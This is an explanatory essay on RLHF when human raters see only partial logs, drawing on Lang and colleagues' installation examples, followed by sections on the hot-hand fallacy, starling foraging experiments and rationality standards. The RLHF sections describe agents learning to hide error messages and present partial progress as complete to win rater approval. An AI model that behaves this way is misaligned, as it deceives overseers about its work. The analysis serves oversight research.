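A suspicious rater thinks there is only a 10% chance that a log ending with Python means a successful quiet install. They therefore value that log at 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5 points. A trusting rater puts the chance at 90% and values the same log at 4.5. The average values of the three options are then:

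| | True value | Suspicious rater | Trusting rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet install | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Verbose install | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Stop | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The quiet install is best, but an agent trained on the suspicious rater's judgments learns to use the verbose install, and one trained on the trusting rater's judgments learns to stop. The learned behavior switches from the verbose install to stopping when the rater puts the chance of a quiet success at 30%. No belief about that chance leads the agent to learn the quiet install, because stopping always produces the log that ends with Python, while the quiet install produces it only half the time and an error message otherwise. The rater would have to prefer the error message for the quiet install to beat stopping.

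Lang and colleagues give another example, in which no way of scoring the logs would teach the agent to prefer the best action. One action always produces log X, another always produces log Y, and the best action usually produces Y but sometimes X. If the rater scores one log higher, the agent learns the action that always produces that log. If the rater scores them equally, the agent has no reason to prefer the best action.

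### How the rater's beliefs enter the scores

Lang and colleagues describe such cases in general with a matrix $\mathbf{B}$ of the rater's beliefs. It has a row for each possible log $\vec o$ and a column for each possible sequence of events $\vec s$, and each entry is the probability the rater gives to those events after reading that log. In the NumPy example, most rows contain a single 1, because only one sequence of events could have produced the log. The suspicious rater's row for the log that ends with Python has 0.1 under the successful quiet install and 0.9 under stopping.

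Let $G(\vec s)$ be the return, the total value of what happened, and $O(\vec s)$ the log it produces. The return as it looks to the rater is

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = (\mathbf{B} \cdot G)(O(\vec s)),$$

which is the average return of the events that the rater thinks might lie behind the log. Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything. If the same events always produce the same log, it therefore learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ in place of $G$, apart from a constant, however many comparisons the rater makes.

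In this notation, the overestimation and underestimation errors from the bridge example are

$$E^+(\vec s) = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) - G(\vec s)), \qquad E^-(\vec s) = \max(0,\, G(\vec s) - G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)).$$

A successful quiet install is worth 5 points, but the suspicious rater values it at 0.5, underestimating it by 4.5. Half of the attempts succeed, and the rater judges failures correctly, so the rater underestimates an attempt by 2.25 points on average.

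### What a badly trained agent must be doing

Let $J(\pi)$ be the true average return of a policy $\pi$ (a way of behaving), and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ its average return as it looks to the rater. With bars for averages, the definitions give

$$\overline{E}^+(\pi) - \overline{E}^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi).$$

Suppose that training produces a policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ that is worse than the best policy, $\pi^*$. It looks at least as good to the rater, since training maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$, but its true return is lower. The right side of the equation is therefore larger for $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ than for $\pi^*$, and so is the left side:

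$$\left[\overline{E}^+(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - \overline{E}^+(\pi^*)\right] + \left[\overline{E}^-(\pi^*) - \overline{E}^-(\pi_{\text{obs}})\right] > 0.$$

At least one of the brackets must be positive. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation if the rater overestimates $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ more than $\pi^*$. They call it overjustification if the rater underestimates $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ less than $\pi^*$, because the agent has given up real value and the rater now undervalues the agent less.

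The suspicious rater in the NumPy example causes overjustification. Switching from the quiet to the verbose install lowers the agent's true score by 0.5 points but raises the rater's estimate of it by 1.75. Together, these changes remove 2.25 points of underestimation. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who meets an advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan what to do next. If they spend the whole hour on last week's work, the advisor learns more about it, but they have no time left to plan.

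The two labels describe the rater's errors and imply nothing about the agent's intentions. They also cover more cases than their names suggest. With the trusting rater, the agent stops and the rater overestimates the value of stopping by 4.5 points. This counts as deceptive inflation even though the agent has hidden nothing. It also counts as overjustification, even though the agent has not justified anything by stopping, because the trusting rater would have undervalued the quiet install by 0.25 and doesn't undervalue stopping at all.

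The theorem also allows the trained agent to look worse than it is. Suppose that options worth 10 and −100 points leave the same log, and options worth 8 and 6 leave another. A rater who finds all four equally likely values the first log at −45 and the second at 7. Training therefore rejects the 10-point option, because it leaves the same log as the −100-point one. If the 6-point option sometimes leads to the −100 outcome, training picks the 8-point option, which the rater undervalues by 1 point.

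### When the right choice is to stop

The other installation example involves CUDA, software for running computations on Nvidia graphics cards. After installing the card's drivers, the agent can stop, try to install CUDA with normal logging, which records both success and failure, or try to install it with error messages hidden. If the installation fails while error messages are hidden, the log is the same as if the agent had stopped after the drivers.

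Once the drivers are in place, a successful install is worth a further 10 points, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and stopping 0. Lang and colleagues test two settings. In the first, the install succeeds 50% of the time, and the rater puts the chance that a log showing the drivers but nothing about CUDA hides a failure at 50%. In the second, the install succeeds only 10% of the time, and the rater puts that chance at 90%.

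| | True value, 50% success | Rater's value | True value, 10% success | Rater's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal install | 2.5 | 2.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| Install with errors hidden | 2 | 3.5 | −4.4 | −3.86 |
| Stop | 0 | −3 | 0 | −5.4 |

In the first setting, the agent learns to hide its errors. In the second, the agent should stop, but the rater assumes that an agent with an empty log is probably hiding a failure. The agent therefore learns to attempt an install that fails nine times out of ten, because the rater prefers a visible failure.

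A more trusting rater would not solve this, because if suspicion falls below 5/6 (about 83%), the agent learns to hide errors instead. Stopping can't get the highest average rating at any level of suspicion as long as the install has some chance of success, because an attempt with errors hidden produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success.

In the first setting, though, the agent would have learned to choose the normal install, which is the best choice there, if the rater's suspicion had been above 5/6. Such suspicion discourages the agent from hiding errors when an install is worth trying, but it can also lead raters to penalize a sound decision not to try.

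### Correcting for what the rater believes

A learning algorithm can account for the rater's beliefs if it has them as input. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated rater whose belief matrix they knew exactly. They trained one learner in the standard way and gave another the belief matrix, so it could search for rewards that explained the rater's choices between logs. Each learner then computed the best policy under the rewards it had inferred.

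| Task and chance of success | Rater's belief about the empty log | Standard learner | Corrected learner | Rater's average error about the corrected choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | 1.5 too high |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Normal install | Stops (best) | 5.4 too low |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Stops | Quiet install (best) | 0.25 too low |
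| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Verbose install | Quiet install (best) | 2.25 too low |

In the last case, the learner can infer that the suspicious rater values the log ending with Python at 0.5 points. It can treat this as a weighted average of two unknown values, with 0.1 on a quiet success and 0.9 on stopping. It can find the value of stopping from other logs. If the agent stops before installing anything, or tries NumPy first and fails, the rater can tell what happened, and their choices show that failing is 1 point worse than stopping. If each state has its own reward and these rewards add up, the same difference must apply after Python is installed. A failure at that point is worth −1, so stopping is worth 0 and a quiet success is worth 0.5 / 0.1 = 5.

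The correction doesn't change what the rater sees. The corrected agent uses the quiet install, which is worth 2 points but still looks to the rater like −0.25. The verbose agent it replaces looked like 1.5, so a developer who measured progress by the rater's scores would conclude that the correction had made the agent worse.

The learner also needs an accurate estimate of the rater's beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in this estimate cause only small errors in the inferred returns, provided that the feedback could have identified the returns in the first place. But the errors may have to be very small. If the learner in the NumPy example assumes that the rater's belief is 20% when it is really 10%, it infers that a quiet success is worth 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 points. The quiet install then seems worth 0.75 on average, and the learner picks the verbose one again. Any assumption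 above 12.5% leads to the same mistake.

### Goals that the feedback can't reveal

The corrected learner failed in the first CUDA setting even with an exact model of the rater's beliefs. A successful install leaves the same log whether or not the agent chose to hide errors, so the rater's choices reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the rater finds them equally likely, an average of 10 fits the true values, which are 10 for each. It also fits values of 0 for a success with normal logging and 20 for a success with errors hidden. A learner that infers the second pair of values will hide errors, and more comparisons will never correct it.

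Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. A return function $\tilde G$ fits the rater's choices as well as the true one if

$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad \mathbf{B} \cdot G' = 0,$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ comes from adding up rewards for individual states. The condition on $G'$ means that its gains and losses cancel out in the rater's average for every log. In the NumPy example, no such $G'$ exists except zero, because the other logs determine the value of stopping.

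The learner's success in the second CUDA setting was luck, as Lang and colleagues acknowledge. The rater values the empty log at −5.4, which is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × (−6). A person who valued stopping at −4 and a hidden failure at about −5.6 would give it the same value, and for that person the normal install, at −3.5, really would be better than stopping. The rater is equally suspicious when the log is completely empty, so they never see an agent that has clearly just stopped. Their ratings therefore don't show whether they dislike stopping or only suspect that something went wrong.

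Lang and colleagues construct a case in which correcting for raters' beliefs can backfire, because some of the return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behavior than the standard learner's.

### Beliefs about features

People who read a long log don't assign a probability to every sequence of events that could have produced it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that beliefs a researcher specifies by hand do not carry over to open-ended tasks. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose a less demanding model of human judgment, in which people judge behavior by a limited number of features.

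For a piece of code, the features might be whether it works, whether it is simple, and whether it has a syntax error or a security vulnerability. Each has a weight that reflects how much the person cares about it. The true value of the code is the weighted sum of the features it has, while the person's score uses the features they believe it has.

Suppose a reviewer gives 3 points for working code and takes away 10 for a vulnerability. They wrongly suspect a vulnerability in a safe, working program, so they score it −7. Standard training would treat −7 as the value of that program. A learner with access to the reviewer's beliefs would apply the penalty to vulnerabilities instead and value the safe program at 3.

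The learner also needs the right examples. In one of Lang and Forré's cases, the only vulnerable program is one whose vulnerability the reviewer misses. The learner then cannot tell from the scores whether the reviewer dislikes vulnerabilities, likes them, or is indifferent to them. Adding one program in which the reviewer notices the vulnerability removes the ambiguity. The misread program then does no harm, as long as the learner knows the reviewer misread it.

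Lang and Forré also show that the learner's list of features doesn't have to match the person's. A richer list is enough if it can express everything the person might care about and believe, and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest taking the features from the internal workings of large AI models, but they did not test this.

### Evidence from people and AI judges

Studies with real people have mostly found that raters overestimate performance. Lang and Forré describe an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. The raters sometimes rewarded the hand for being in front of the ball, because from the camera's position this looked like a grasp. Lang and Forré also cite 2024 work by Wen and colleagues, in which language models misled people with limited time or expertise into overestimating the models' performance.

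People can also undervalue behavior when nothing is hidden from them. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots, with each clip's true return shown on the screen as a reference. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the clip with the lower return because the other looked clumsy or indirect. The researchers don't regard this as a mistake, because the purpose of collecting preferences is to capture human judgments that differ from a programmed reward.

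AI judges that evaluate other AI agents' computer use are the closest match to the installation examples. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two automatic evaluators with human verdicts on 120 tasks. A language model judging from screenshots matched the human verdicts on 95 tasks, and a program that inspected the final state of the software matched them on 113. In developer tools, the screenshots showed only a small part of the terminal, so the language model had to infer the rest.

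These judges make errors in both directions. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes an agent that put a playback queue in the order the user had asked for. Only the app's database showed the result, and both comparison judges failed the agent. The same judges passed an agent that had recorded three clips when the user wanted one video. *StructAgent* (2026) also reports wrongful rejections and acceptances when the evidence is in files or terminal output. When its researchers asked a judge to pick the best of five attempts, the picks were near random or worse until they gave the judge details such as the final contents of a spreadsheet. They conclude that judging quality is "bounded by evidence, not reasoning".

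That conclusion may be too strong, because judges can also overlook evidence they are shown. In *EVIDENT* (2026), judges looking at raw screenshots agreed with people 58–72% of the time. Agreement rose to 89–97% when a separate step first extracted the relevant evidence from the screenshots.

Judges can also disagree about how much evidence is enough. In one *EVIDENT* task, a person and a GPT model accepted an answer that the agent had found in search results, but Qwen and Gemini models required the agent to open the city's alerts page. If the search results were already reliable, training an agent on the stricter verdicts would teach it overjustification, in this case opening a page it didn't need.

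Lang and colleagues assume that the log depends only on what happened, but many agents now write the report that people use to judge them. *DecepEval* (2026) warns that if people see only the final report, incentives can lead agents to present partial progress as complete. People who know this have good reason to doubt a short report that a task is finished. But if they doubt every such report, they will also undervalue agents that finished the task and reported it briefly and honestly.

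## The hot hand and the starlings: two apparent errors re-examined

Researchers who study decision-making are also evaluators, because they work out what a person or an animal should believe or choose and treat departures from that standard as errors. Two well-known examples are basketball fans who believe in shooting streaks and birds that give up most of their food for information they can't use. Later work changed how researchers understand the apparent error in both cases, but found that only the fans were faulted for something they had right.

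### The claim that shooting streaks are an illusion

Many players, coaches and fans believe in the hot hand, the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely than usual to make the next one. In 1985, the psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky asked 100 fans about an imaginary player who makes half of their shots. On average, the fans expected the player to make 61% of shots after a hit and 42% after a miss.

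The psychologists then looked for streaks in real shooting. Game records are hard to interpret, because defenders may guard a successful player more closely and the player may try harder shots. So they also ran an experiment with 26 players from Cornell University's teams. Most took 100 shots, with no defender, from a distance where they were expected to make about half.

The players made 49% of their shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.49). The psychologists concluded that the shots behaved like coin tosses and that belief in the hot hand was a "powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion". Most researchers accepted this conclusion for the next three decades.

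Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) proved in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* that the percentages after hits and after misses will not be equal on average, even if a player's shots are independent of each other. The comparison wrongly assumes that they will be.

### Eight sequences of three coin flips

Suppose you flip a fair coin three times and write down every flip that comes straight after a head. You then work out what share of the flips you wrote down were heads. There are eight equally likely sequences:

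| Sequence | Flips written down | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | undefined |
| TTH | none | undefined |
| THT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

In the first two sequences there is nothing to write down. The average share in the other six is

$$\frac{0 + 1 + 0 + 0 + \tfrac12 + 1}{6} = \frac{5}{12},$$

or about 42%.

The coin is still fair, and four of the eight flips written down in the table are heads. The average share of heads is below one half because every sequence counts equally, however many flips it contributes. HHH contributes two heads but gets the same weight as HTT, which contributes one tail.

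To see why this works against heads, suppose the first flip is a head. If the second is a tail, it is the only flip you write down, so it determines the whole share. If the second is a head, you also write down the third, so the second determines only half the share.

Weighting each sequence by its number of recorded flips would give the right answer, 1/2. But the 1985 study calculated a difference for each player and then averaged them, which gave each player's sequence the same weight.

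For flips that follow at least one head, Miller and Sanjurjo derive the expected share of heads in $n$ flips of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$:

$$\frac{n}{n-1} \cdot \frac{p - \frac{1-(1-p)^n}{n}}{1-(1-p)^{n-1}}.$$

With a fair coin, this gives 5/12 (41.7%) for three flips, 40.5% for four and 49.5% for 100. The bias after a single head has almost disappeared by 100 flips, but it is much larger after long streaks. In a sequence of 100 flips, the expected share of heads among flips that follow five heads in a row is about 35%.

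The researchers describe a lottery ticket that exploits the effect. It costs \$5, and the seller flips a coin four times and writes down the flips that follow a head. The ticket pays \$10 if more than half of these are heads and nothing if fewer than half are. If exactly half are heads, or there are none to write down, the seller starts again. Of the 14 sequences with at least one flip to write down, four win, six lose and four lead to a restart, so the buyer wins 40% of the time and the ticket is worth \$4, even though it looks like a fair bet.

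### The shooting data after the correction

The 1985 study subtracted each player's shooting percentage after three misses from their percentage after three hits. For a player who takes 100 independent shots and makes half, the percentage after three hits is below 50% on average, and the percentage after three misses is above 50%. The expected difference is −8 percentage points, so a player who shot equally well after hits and misses would be showing some sign of streaks.

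Miller and Sanjurjo calculated the expected difference for each Cornell player from that player's own shooting percentage and number of shots, and used it to correct the results. The average difference rose from +3 to +13 points, with a standard error of 4.7 (p < 0.01). For comparison, the best three-point shooter in the 2015–16 NBA season was 12 points more accurate than the median one. Excluding one player who never took a shot after three hits in a row, 19 of the 25 players had a positive difference after the correction, up from 15.

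They also used a test that needs no correction. It shuffles the order of each player's hits and misses many times and compares the real difference with the shuffled ones. The bias affects the real and shuffled sequences alike, so it can't create a difference between them. They found significant streaks with this test too (p < 0.01).

The correction also raised the estimates from other experiments. In a 2013 replication, Olympic players took only 40 shots each, so the expected difference without streaks was −20 percentage points. The observed difference was −2, which becomes +18 after the correction. The corrected averages in three other sets of shooting data were between +4 and +8.

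These figures may understate how much better players get when they are hot. A player in ordinary form sometimes makes three shots in a row by luck, so the shots after three hits are a mix of hot and ordinary ones. The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in *gilovich doubles hot hand denial* (2017) that this mixing and the bias together can make even a large effect look like zero.

Miller and Sanjurjo concluded that belief in the hot hand is not an illusion. *A Cold Shower for the Hot Hand Fallacy* (Miller and Sanjurjo, 2024) reports strong evidence of the hot hand across four controlled experiments, and in the same players in sessions up to six months apart.

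### How strong the evidence for streaks is

Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, accept the correction but find that the evidence in the 1985 data comes largely from one player, who made 16 of 17 shots, then missed 15 of 18, and then made 16 in a row. After adjusting for having tested 26 people, they could consistently rule out chance only for this player.

They also ran eight tests on the whole group, applying two measures to streaks of one, two, three and four shots. Four tests were significant at the 5% level, but only one was still significant without the exceptional player.

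The count of 19 players out of 25 depends less on any one person. Without the exceptional player, it is 18 out of 24, and a count at least that high would happen by chance only about 1% of the time if positive and negative results were equally likely. They probably aren't quite, because the differences that chance produces are skewed, so even after the correction slightly more than half of players without streaks would probably have a positive result.

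The larger problem is the number of shots. Ritzwoller and Romano consider a case in which half of the players are streaky, and a streaky player's chance of a hit rises or falls by 3.8 points after hits or misses. They regard this as near the upper end of what is realistic, given how much accuracy varies between NBA players. If a single hit or miss is enough to change a player's accuracy, the number of shots needed to detect the effect is about

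$$\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha} - z_{1-\beta}}{2\zeta\epsilon}\right)^2,$$

where $\zeta$ is the share of streaky players, $\epsilon$ is the change in accuracy, $\alpha$ is the significance level, $\beta$ is the desired chance of detection, and $z$ stands for quantiles of the normal distribution. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, this comes to about 4,300 shots. If accuracy changes only after three hits or misses in a row, their analysis implies about 17,000. The Cornell players took 2,515 shots between them.

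The 1985 experiment could not show that streaks are absent or how large they usually are. But Ritzwoller and Romano agree that there is strong evidence that some players shoot in streaks some of the time. The original conclusion, that players' shots are like coin tosses and belief in the hot hand is simply an illusion, was wrong.

### Whether fans still overrate the effect

Fans can be right that streaks exist and still exaggerate them. In *Explaining to Gilovich about the hot hand* (2015), Gelman argues that the 1985 study was wrong about shooting but right that fans believe the effect is much larger than it is.

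Simonsohn (2020), in *The Hot-Hand Artifact for Dummies & Behavioral Scientists*, supports this view with two results from the original study that the bias doesn't affect. One concerns free throws, which players often take in pairs. The fans expected a player who makes 70% of free throws to make 74% of second throws after making the first and 66% after missing it, a difference of 8 points. Later studies with much more data found that the real difference is between 0 and 2 points.

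Miller and Sanjurjo consider free throws a poor test, because fans don't usually call one successful throw a hot hand. Simonsohn replies that this makes free throws a good test of what people believe, since the fans expected a streak even where there was little reason to.

The other result comes from bets that the Cornell players made before each shot. Making the previous shot had a correlation of 0.40 with betting on a hit, but only 0.05 with making the next shot. Simonsohn simulated a player who shoots like the least accurate player in the NBA after a miss and like the most accurate after three hits. Even this player's consecutive shots had a correlation of only 0.17.

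Miller and Sanjurjo object that bets are a poor measure of how strong a belief is. Someone who thinks the chance of a hit has risen from 49.9% to 50.1% might switch from betting on a miss to betting on a hit, though their belief has barely changed. Simonsohn answers that people rarely bet so mechanically. The pattern was also strong for players whose accuracy was far from 50%, where such a small change in belief shouldn't affect the bet.

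The fans' survey answers also look exaggerated. The fans expected a difference of 19 percentage points after a single shot, but a correlation of 0.05 corresponds to about 5, and the correction for single shots adds only 1 more. However, Ritzwoller and Romano warn that the survey asked about an imaginary player and that its wording may have suggested streaks. They found no measure of people's beliefs that is directly comparable with measurements of shooting.

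There is better evidence that people can partly tell who is hot. In Miller and Sanjurjo's reanalysis of the bets, players' shooting percentage was about 7 points higher when the bettor had predicted a hit. In another experiment, semi-professional players ranked their teammates by how much they improve after three hits, without seeing the shots. Their rankings largely agreed with the results, with a correlation of magnitude 0.60.

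This partly answers Molyneux (2017), who argued on Gelman's blog that most fans believe nearly every athlete sometimes gets hot and that spectators can see it happening. Molyneux allowed that the objection would fail if someone could spot hot hands as they happen or identify players who reliably have them. The rankings suggest that teammates can identify such players, at least in practice sessions.

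Acting on a streak can also make sense without a hot hand. Burns (2004), in *Heuristics as beliefs and as behaviors*, separates the question of whether the belief is correct from whether the resulting behavior is useful. Suppose a coach has two new players, one who makes 60% of shots and one who makes 40%, but doesn't know which is which. If one of them makes three shots in a row, the probability that this is the better player is

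$$\frac{0.6^3}{0.6^3 + 0.4^3} \approx 77\%.$$

Giving that player the next shot is then a sound strategy even if every shot is independent, so an evaluator who penalized the coach for believing in streaks would be penalizing a good decision.

### Starlings that chose less food

Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, let captive starlings choose between pecking two keys. One gave food 20% of the time, and its color changed immediately to show whether food was coming. The other gave food 50% of the time, but its color did not show whether food was coming. With either key, the bird had to wait 10 seconds for the outcome and another 25 seconds before the next trial. Knowing the outcome early didn't help, because the bird could not shorten the wait. Earlier experiments had found that pigeons prefer the informative option in this situation.

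The starlings did too. By the end of training, they chose the informative key 99.9% of the time. A bird that always does so gets food in 20 out of 100 trials, compared with 50 for always choosing the other key and 35 for choosing at random. The researchers then made the informative key pay out less and less:

| Informative key pays | Choices of that key | Available food lost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.9% | 60% |
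| 15% | Almost all | 70% |
| 10% | Almost all | 80% |
| 5% | About 75% | About 68% |
| 0% | Almost none | Almost none |

At 5%, the birds differed so much from each other that their average preference was not statistically distinguishable from chance.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether the birds had misunderstood the signals by letting them choose directly between the colors that normally appeared after a choice. The birds picked the color that meant certain food over the two 50% colors 89% and 83% of the time, and the color that meant no food over those same colors only 4% and 6% of the time. So they knew what each color meant and ranked the colors correctly.

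This check doesn't directly test whether the birds knew how often each color appeared. But they went through 140 trials a day with only the informative key available, so they had plenty of opportunity to learn it.

A second experiment changed when the information arrived. For one group, the informative key showed its signal only after the 10-second wait, just before the outcome. These birds chose it less than 1% of the time, while a control group that got the signal at once chose it 98% of the time. Both groups had the same payouts and signal meanings, so the timing caused the difference in their choices.

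For a third group, the researchers removed the color that announced food and kept the one that announced no food. If the pleasant surprise of the good signal was what attracted the birds to the informative key, they should have lost interest in it. At first they did prefer the 50% key. But as they learned how the keys worked, they switched to the informative one, which gave them less food, and ended up choosing it 98% of the time.

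### Why the preference could work in the wild

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the preference by comparing the keys with prey. A bird that sees the insect it is chasing escape can look for another, but a bird in the cage that learns no food is coming still has to wait. If wild birds almost never have to wait after learning this, they may not have evolved to count that time as a loss.

Suppose each chase takes 10 seconds, and ignore the time needed to find prey. The 50% prey gives no early sign of whether it will escape, so the bird spends 20 seconds chasing for each catch. With the 20% prey, the bird knows the outcome at once and abandons the hopeless chases:

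| | Time per meal, 20% informative option | Time per meal, 50% option |
|---|---|---|
| In the cage | 50 seconds | 20 seconds |
| In the wild | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |

In the wild, the figure for the informative option would still be 10 seconds if the bird caught the prey only 10% of the time, because failed chases add nothing to it. This fits the birds' indifference to lower payouts in the cage, but it fits the result at 5% less well, since the theory predicts the same preference at any payout above zero.

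However, leaving out search time affects the comparison. If a bird takes $s$ seconds to find prey, catching one meal takes $5s + 10$ seconds with the informative prey and $2(s + 10)$ with the other. The informative prey is then better only if $s$ is below about 3.3 seconds. With the cage's 25-second gap between trials, a meal would take 135 seconds with the informative prey and 70 with the other, even if the bird could abandon every hopeless chase.

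The researchers respond that wild birds rarely choose between two prey at once. They usually meet one at a time and decide whether to chase it or keep looking. A chase that can be abandoned immediately loses the bird little time, so it is worth starting even if success is unlikely, and the bird can still chase the other kind of prey when it finds one. The birds' choices in the experiments closely matched how quickly they had responded to each key when it appeared alone, which supports this explanation.

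The experiments show that early information drives the preference, but they can't show why the preference evolved. A general dislike of uncertainty could also explain why the birds lost interest in information that came late. The foraging argument plausibly explains why such a dislike would be useful, but nobody measured how well birds with this preference do in the wild.

### A wrong standard and a rule for another environment

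The basketball study compared players with a standard of zero, when the correct standard was about −8 points. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected the standard, the same shots supported the opposite conclusion. The fans had been right that streaks exist, so the researchers made a false rejection when they called that belief an error. The fans may still deserve some criticism for exaggerating.

Vasconcelos and colleagues made no comparable mistake about the starlings. They measured success by the amount of food, calculated the payouts correctly, and found that the birds lost most of what they could have had. The birds also had hundreds of trials a day to learn that they couldn't shorten the wait. Their strategy was unsound in the cage, so they deserved a low score there, but that score doesn't show that starlings are bad at finding food in general.

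The starlings are like the delivery robot with an old map, whose detour made sense while the bridge was closed but wastes time after the bridge reopens.

The two cases also need different remedies. For the hot hand, researchers had to correct their calculation, and fans didn't have to give up their belief in streaks. The starlings, however, had to choose differently to get more food, and delaying the information led them to choose the better key. Training them to ignore early information might also have worked, but the researchers released the birds into the wild after the experiments, where that habit could have left them with less food.

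The environment an evaluator should consider depends on the question. An evaluator predicting how much food the birds will get in the cage should use the cage's payouts. But to judge whether the birds' decision rule is a good one, the evaluator needs to know where the birds will use it. Researchers disagree about whether to consider this when calling a rule rational.

### When hunger looks like inconsistency

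Another study of starlings shows how an animal's condition can mislead an evaluator. Economists usually expect that adding a worse third option, known as a decoy, will not change a rational chooser's preference between two options. Several experiments had found that animals violate this rule.

Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, point out that researchers can describe a decoy to a person, but an animal has to try it many times to learn what it offers. If the decoy provides food, the animal's hunger changes as it learns. They compare this with a person who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later, which nobody would call irrational.

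They offered starlings a larger meal after a longer wait or a smaller meal after a shorter one. The birds also trained with one of two decoys, which supplied different amounts of food overall. The researchers then tested whether the decoys or the difference in food changed the birds' preference:

| What differed between the two treatments | Did preference for the larger meal change? |
|---|---|
| Amount of food, no decoys | Yes (p < 0.01) |
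| Decoys and amount of food | Apparently (p = 0.06) |
| Decoys only, with extra food to equalize intake | No clear change (p = 0.68) |

The birds preferred the larger meal more strongly when they had eaten less. Each group that trained with decoys had only six birds, so the last result doesn't rule out a small effect. But in the group without extra food, the difference in preference also grew during each session as the difference in how much the birds had eaten increased (p = 0.006), which is what hunger would produce.

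The same explanation might apply to an earlier experiment with grey jays, which store food. The jays chose between one raisin a short way inside a tube and three raisins deeper inside, where reaching them seemed riskier. Their preference depended on the choices they had faced before, and the original researchers took this as a sign of biased judgment. But those earlier choices had also let one group collect about 62 raisins each and the other only about 25. The group with fewer raisins was more willing to go deep into the tube, perhaps because it needed the food more.

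Schuck-Paim and colleagues don't claim that hunger explains every reported inconsistency. Where it does, the animals chose consistently given their hunger, and the researchers who called them irrational made a false rejection. Their mistake was in how they applied the rule about decoys, not in the rule itself, because they treated animals in different conditions as if only the options had changed.

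## The dispute over which standard of rationality to apply

Schuck-Paim and colleagues accepted the rule about decoys, but other researchers question whether such rules are the right standard. One school judges people by whether their beliefs and choices are consistent with each other, and the other by how well their strategies work in the environment where they use them, a standard known as ecological rationality.

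### Consistency as the standard

In the 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began a research program on heuristics and biases. A heuristic is a simple rule for making a judgment or choice without using all the available information. Kahneman and Tversky argued that heuristics lead people into predictable errors. They identified these errors by comparing people's answers with logic, probability theory and expected utility theory.

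Expected utility theory recommends the option with the highest average value. If an option $P$ leads to outcome $x_i$ with probability $p_i$, and $u(x_i)$ is how much the person values that outcome, its value is

$$V(P) = \sum_i p_i\, u(x_i).$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains that this formula can describe a person's preferences only if those preferences obey certain axioms. One axiom, transitivity, requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C.

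The best-known error concerns Linda, an imaginary woman who studied philosophy and cares deeply about discrimination. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Researchers in this tradition usually justify the rules on the grounds that following them helps people get what they want, so the case for the rules depends on whether it does. Polonioli (2015), in *Towards a Theory of Adaptive Rationality?*, quotes the psychologist Jonathan Baron, who wrote that if violating logic at every turn led to eternal happiness, the violations would be rational.

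### Fit with the environment as the standard

The economist Herbert Simon compared rational behavior to a pair of scissors, with the mind as one blade and the environment as the other. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd developed this idea into a research program to identify the environments in which a given heuristic works.

The take-the-best heuristic chooses between two options by checking clues in order of importance and stopping at the first one that distinguishes them. Suppose someone is guessing which of two cities is larger, and the correct weights for the three clues are 4, 2 and 1. If only one city has the first clue, it scores at least 4 points and the other at most 3, so checking the remaining clues can't change the answer. The heuristic makes the same choice as adding up all the clues whenever each weight is larger than the sum of those after it.

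Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) report in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* that this condition, or one of two similar ones, held in 90% to 97% of comparisons in a study of 51 real environments. When data are scarce, take-the-best can predict new cases better than a statistical model that uses every clue, because the model also fits random noise.

Arkes and colleagues argue that consistency can't be a universal standard of rationality. Someone who puts the chance that HIV causes AIDS at 1%, and the chance that it doesn't at 99%, has consistent beliefs that could be fatal. Someone who puts those chances at 99.9% and 1% is inconsistent but much closer to the truth. Few people would deny that consistent beliefs can be false. Arkes and colleagues also make three claims about the harder question of whether inconsistency is an error in itself.

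### Whether inconsistency is costly

The traditional argument for consistency is that others can exploit people who lack it. Suppose someone would rather have lottery ticket A than ticket B, but prices A at \$3 and B at \$5. A trader could sell them B for \$5, swap it for A, and buy A back for \$3. The person would lose \$2, and the trader could repeat the process.

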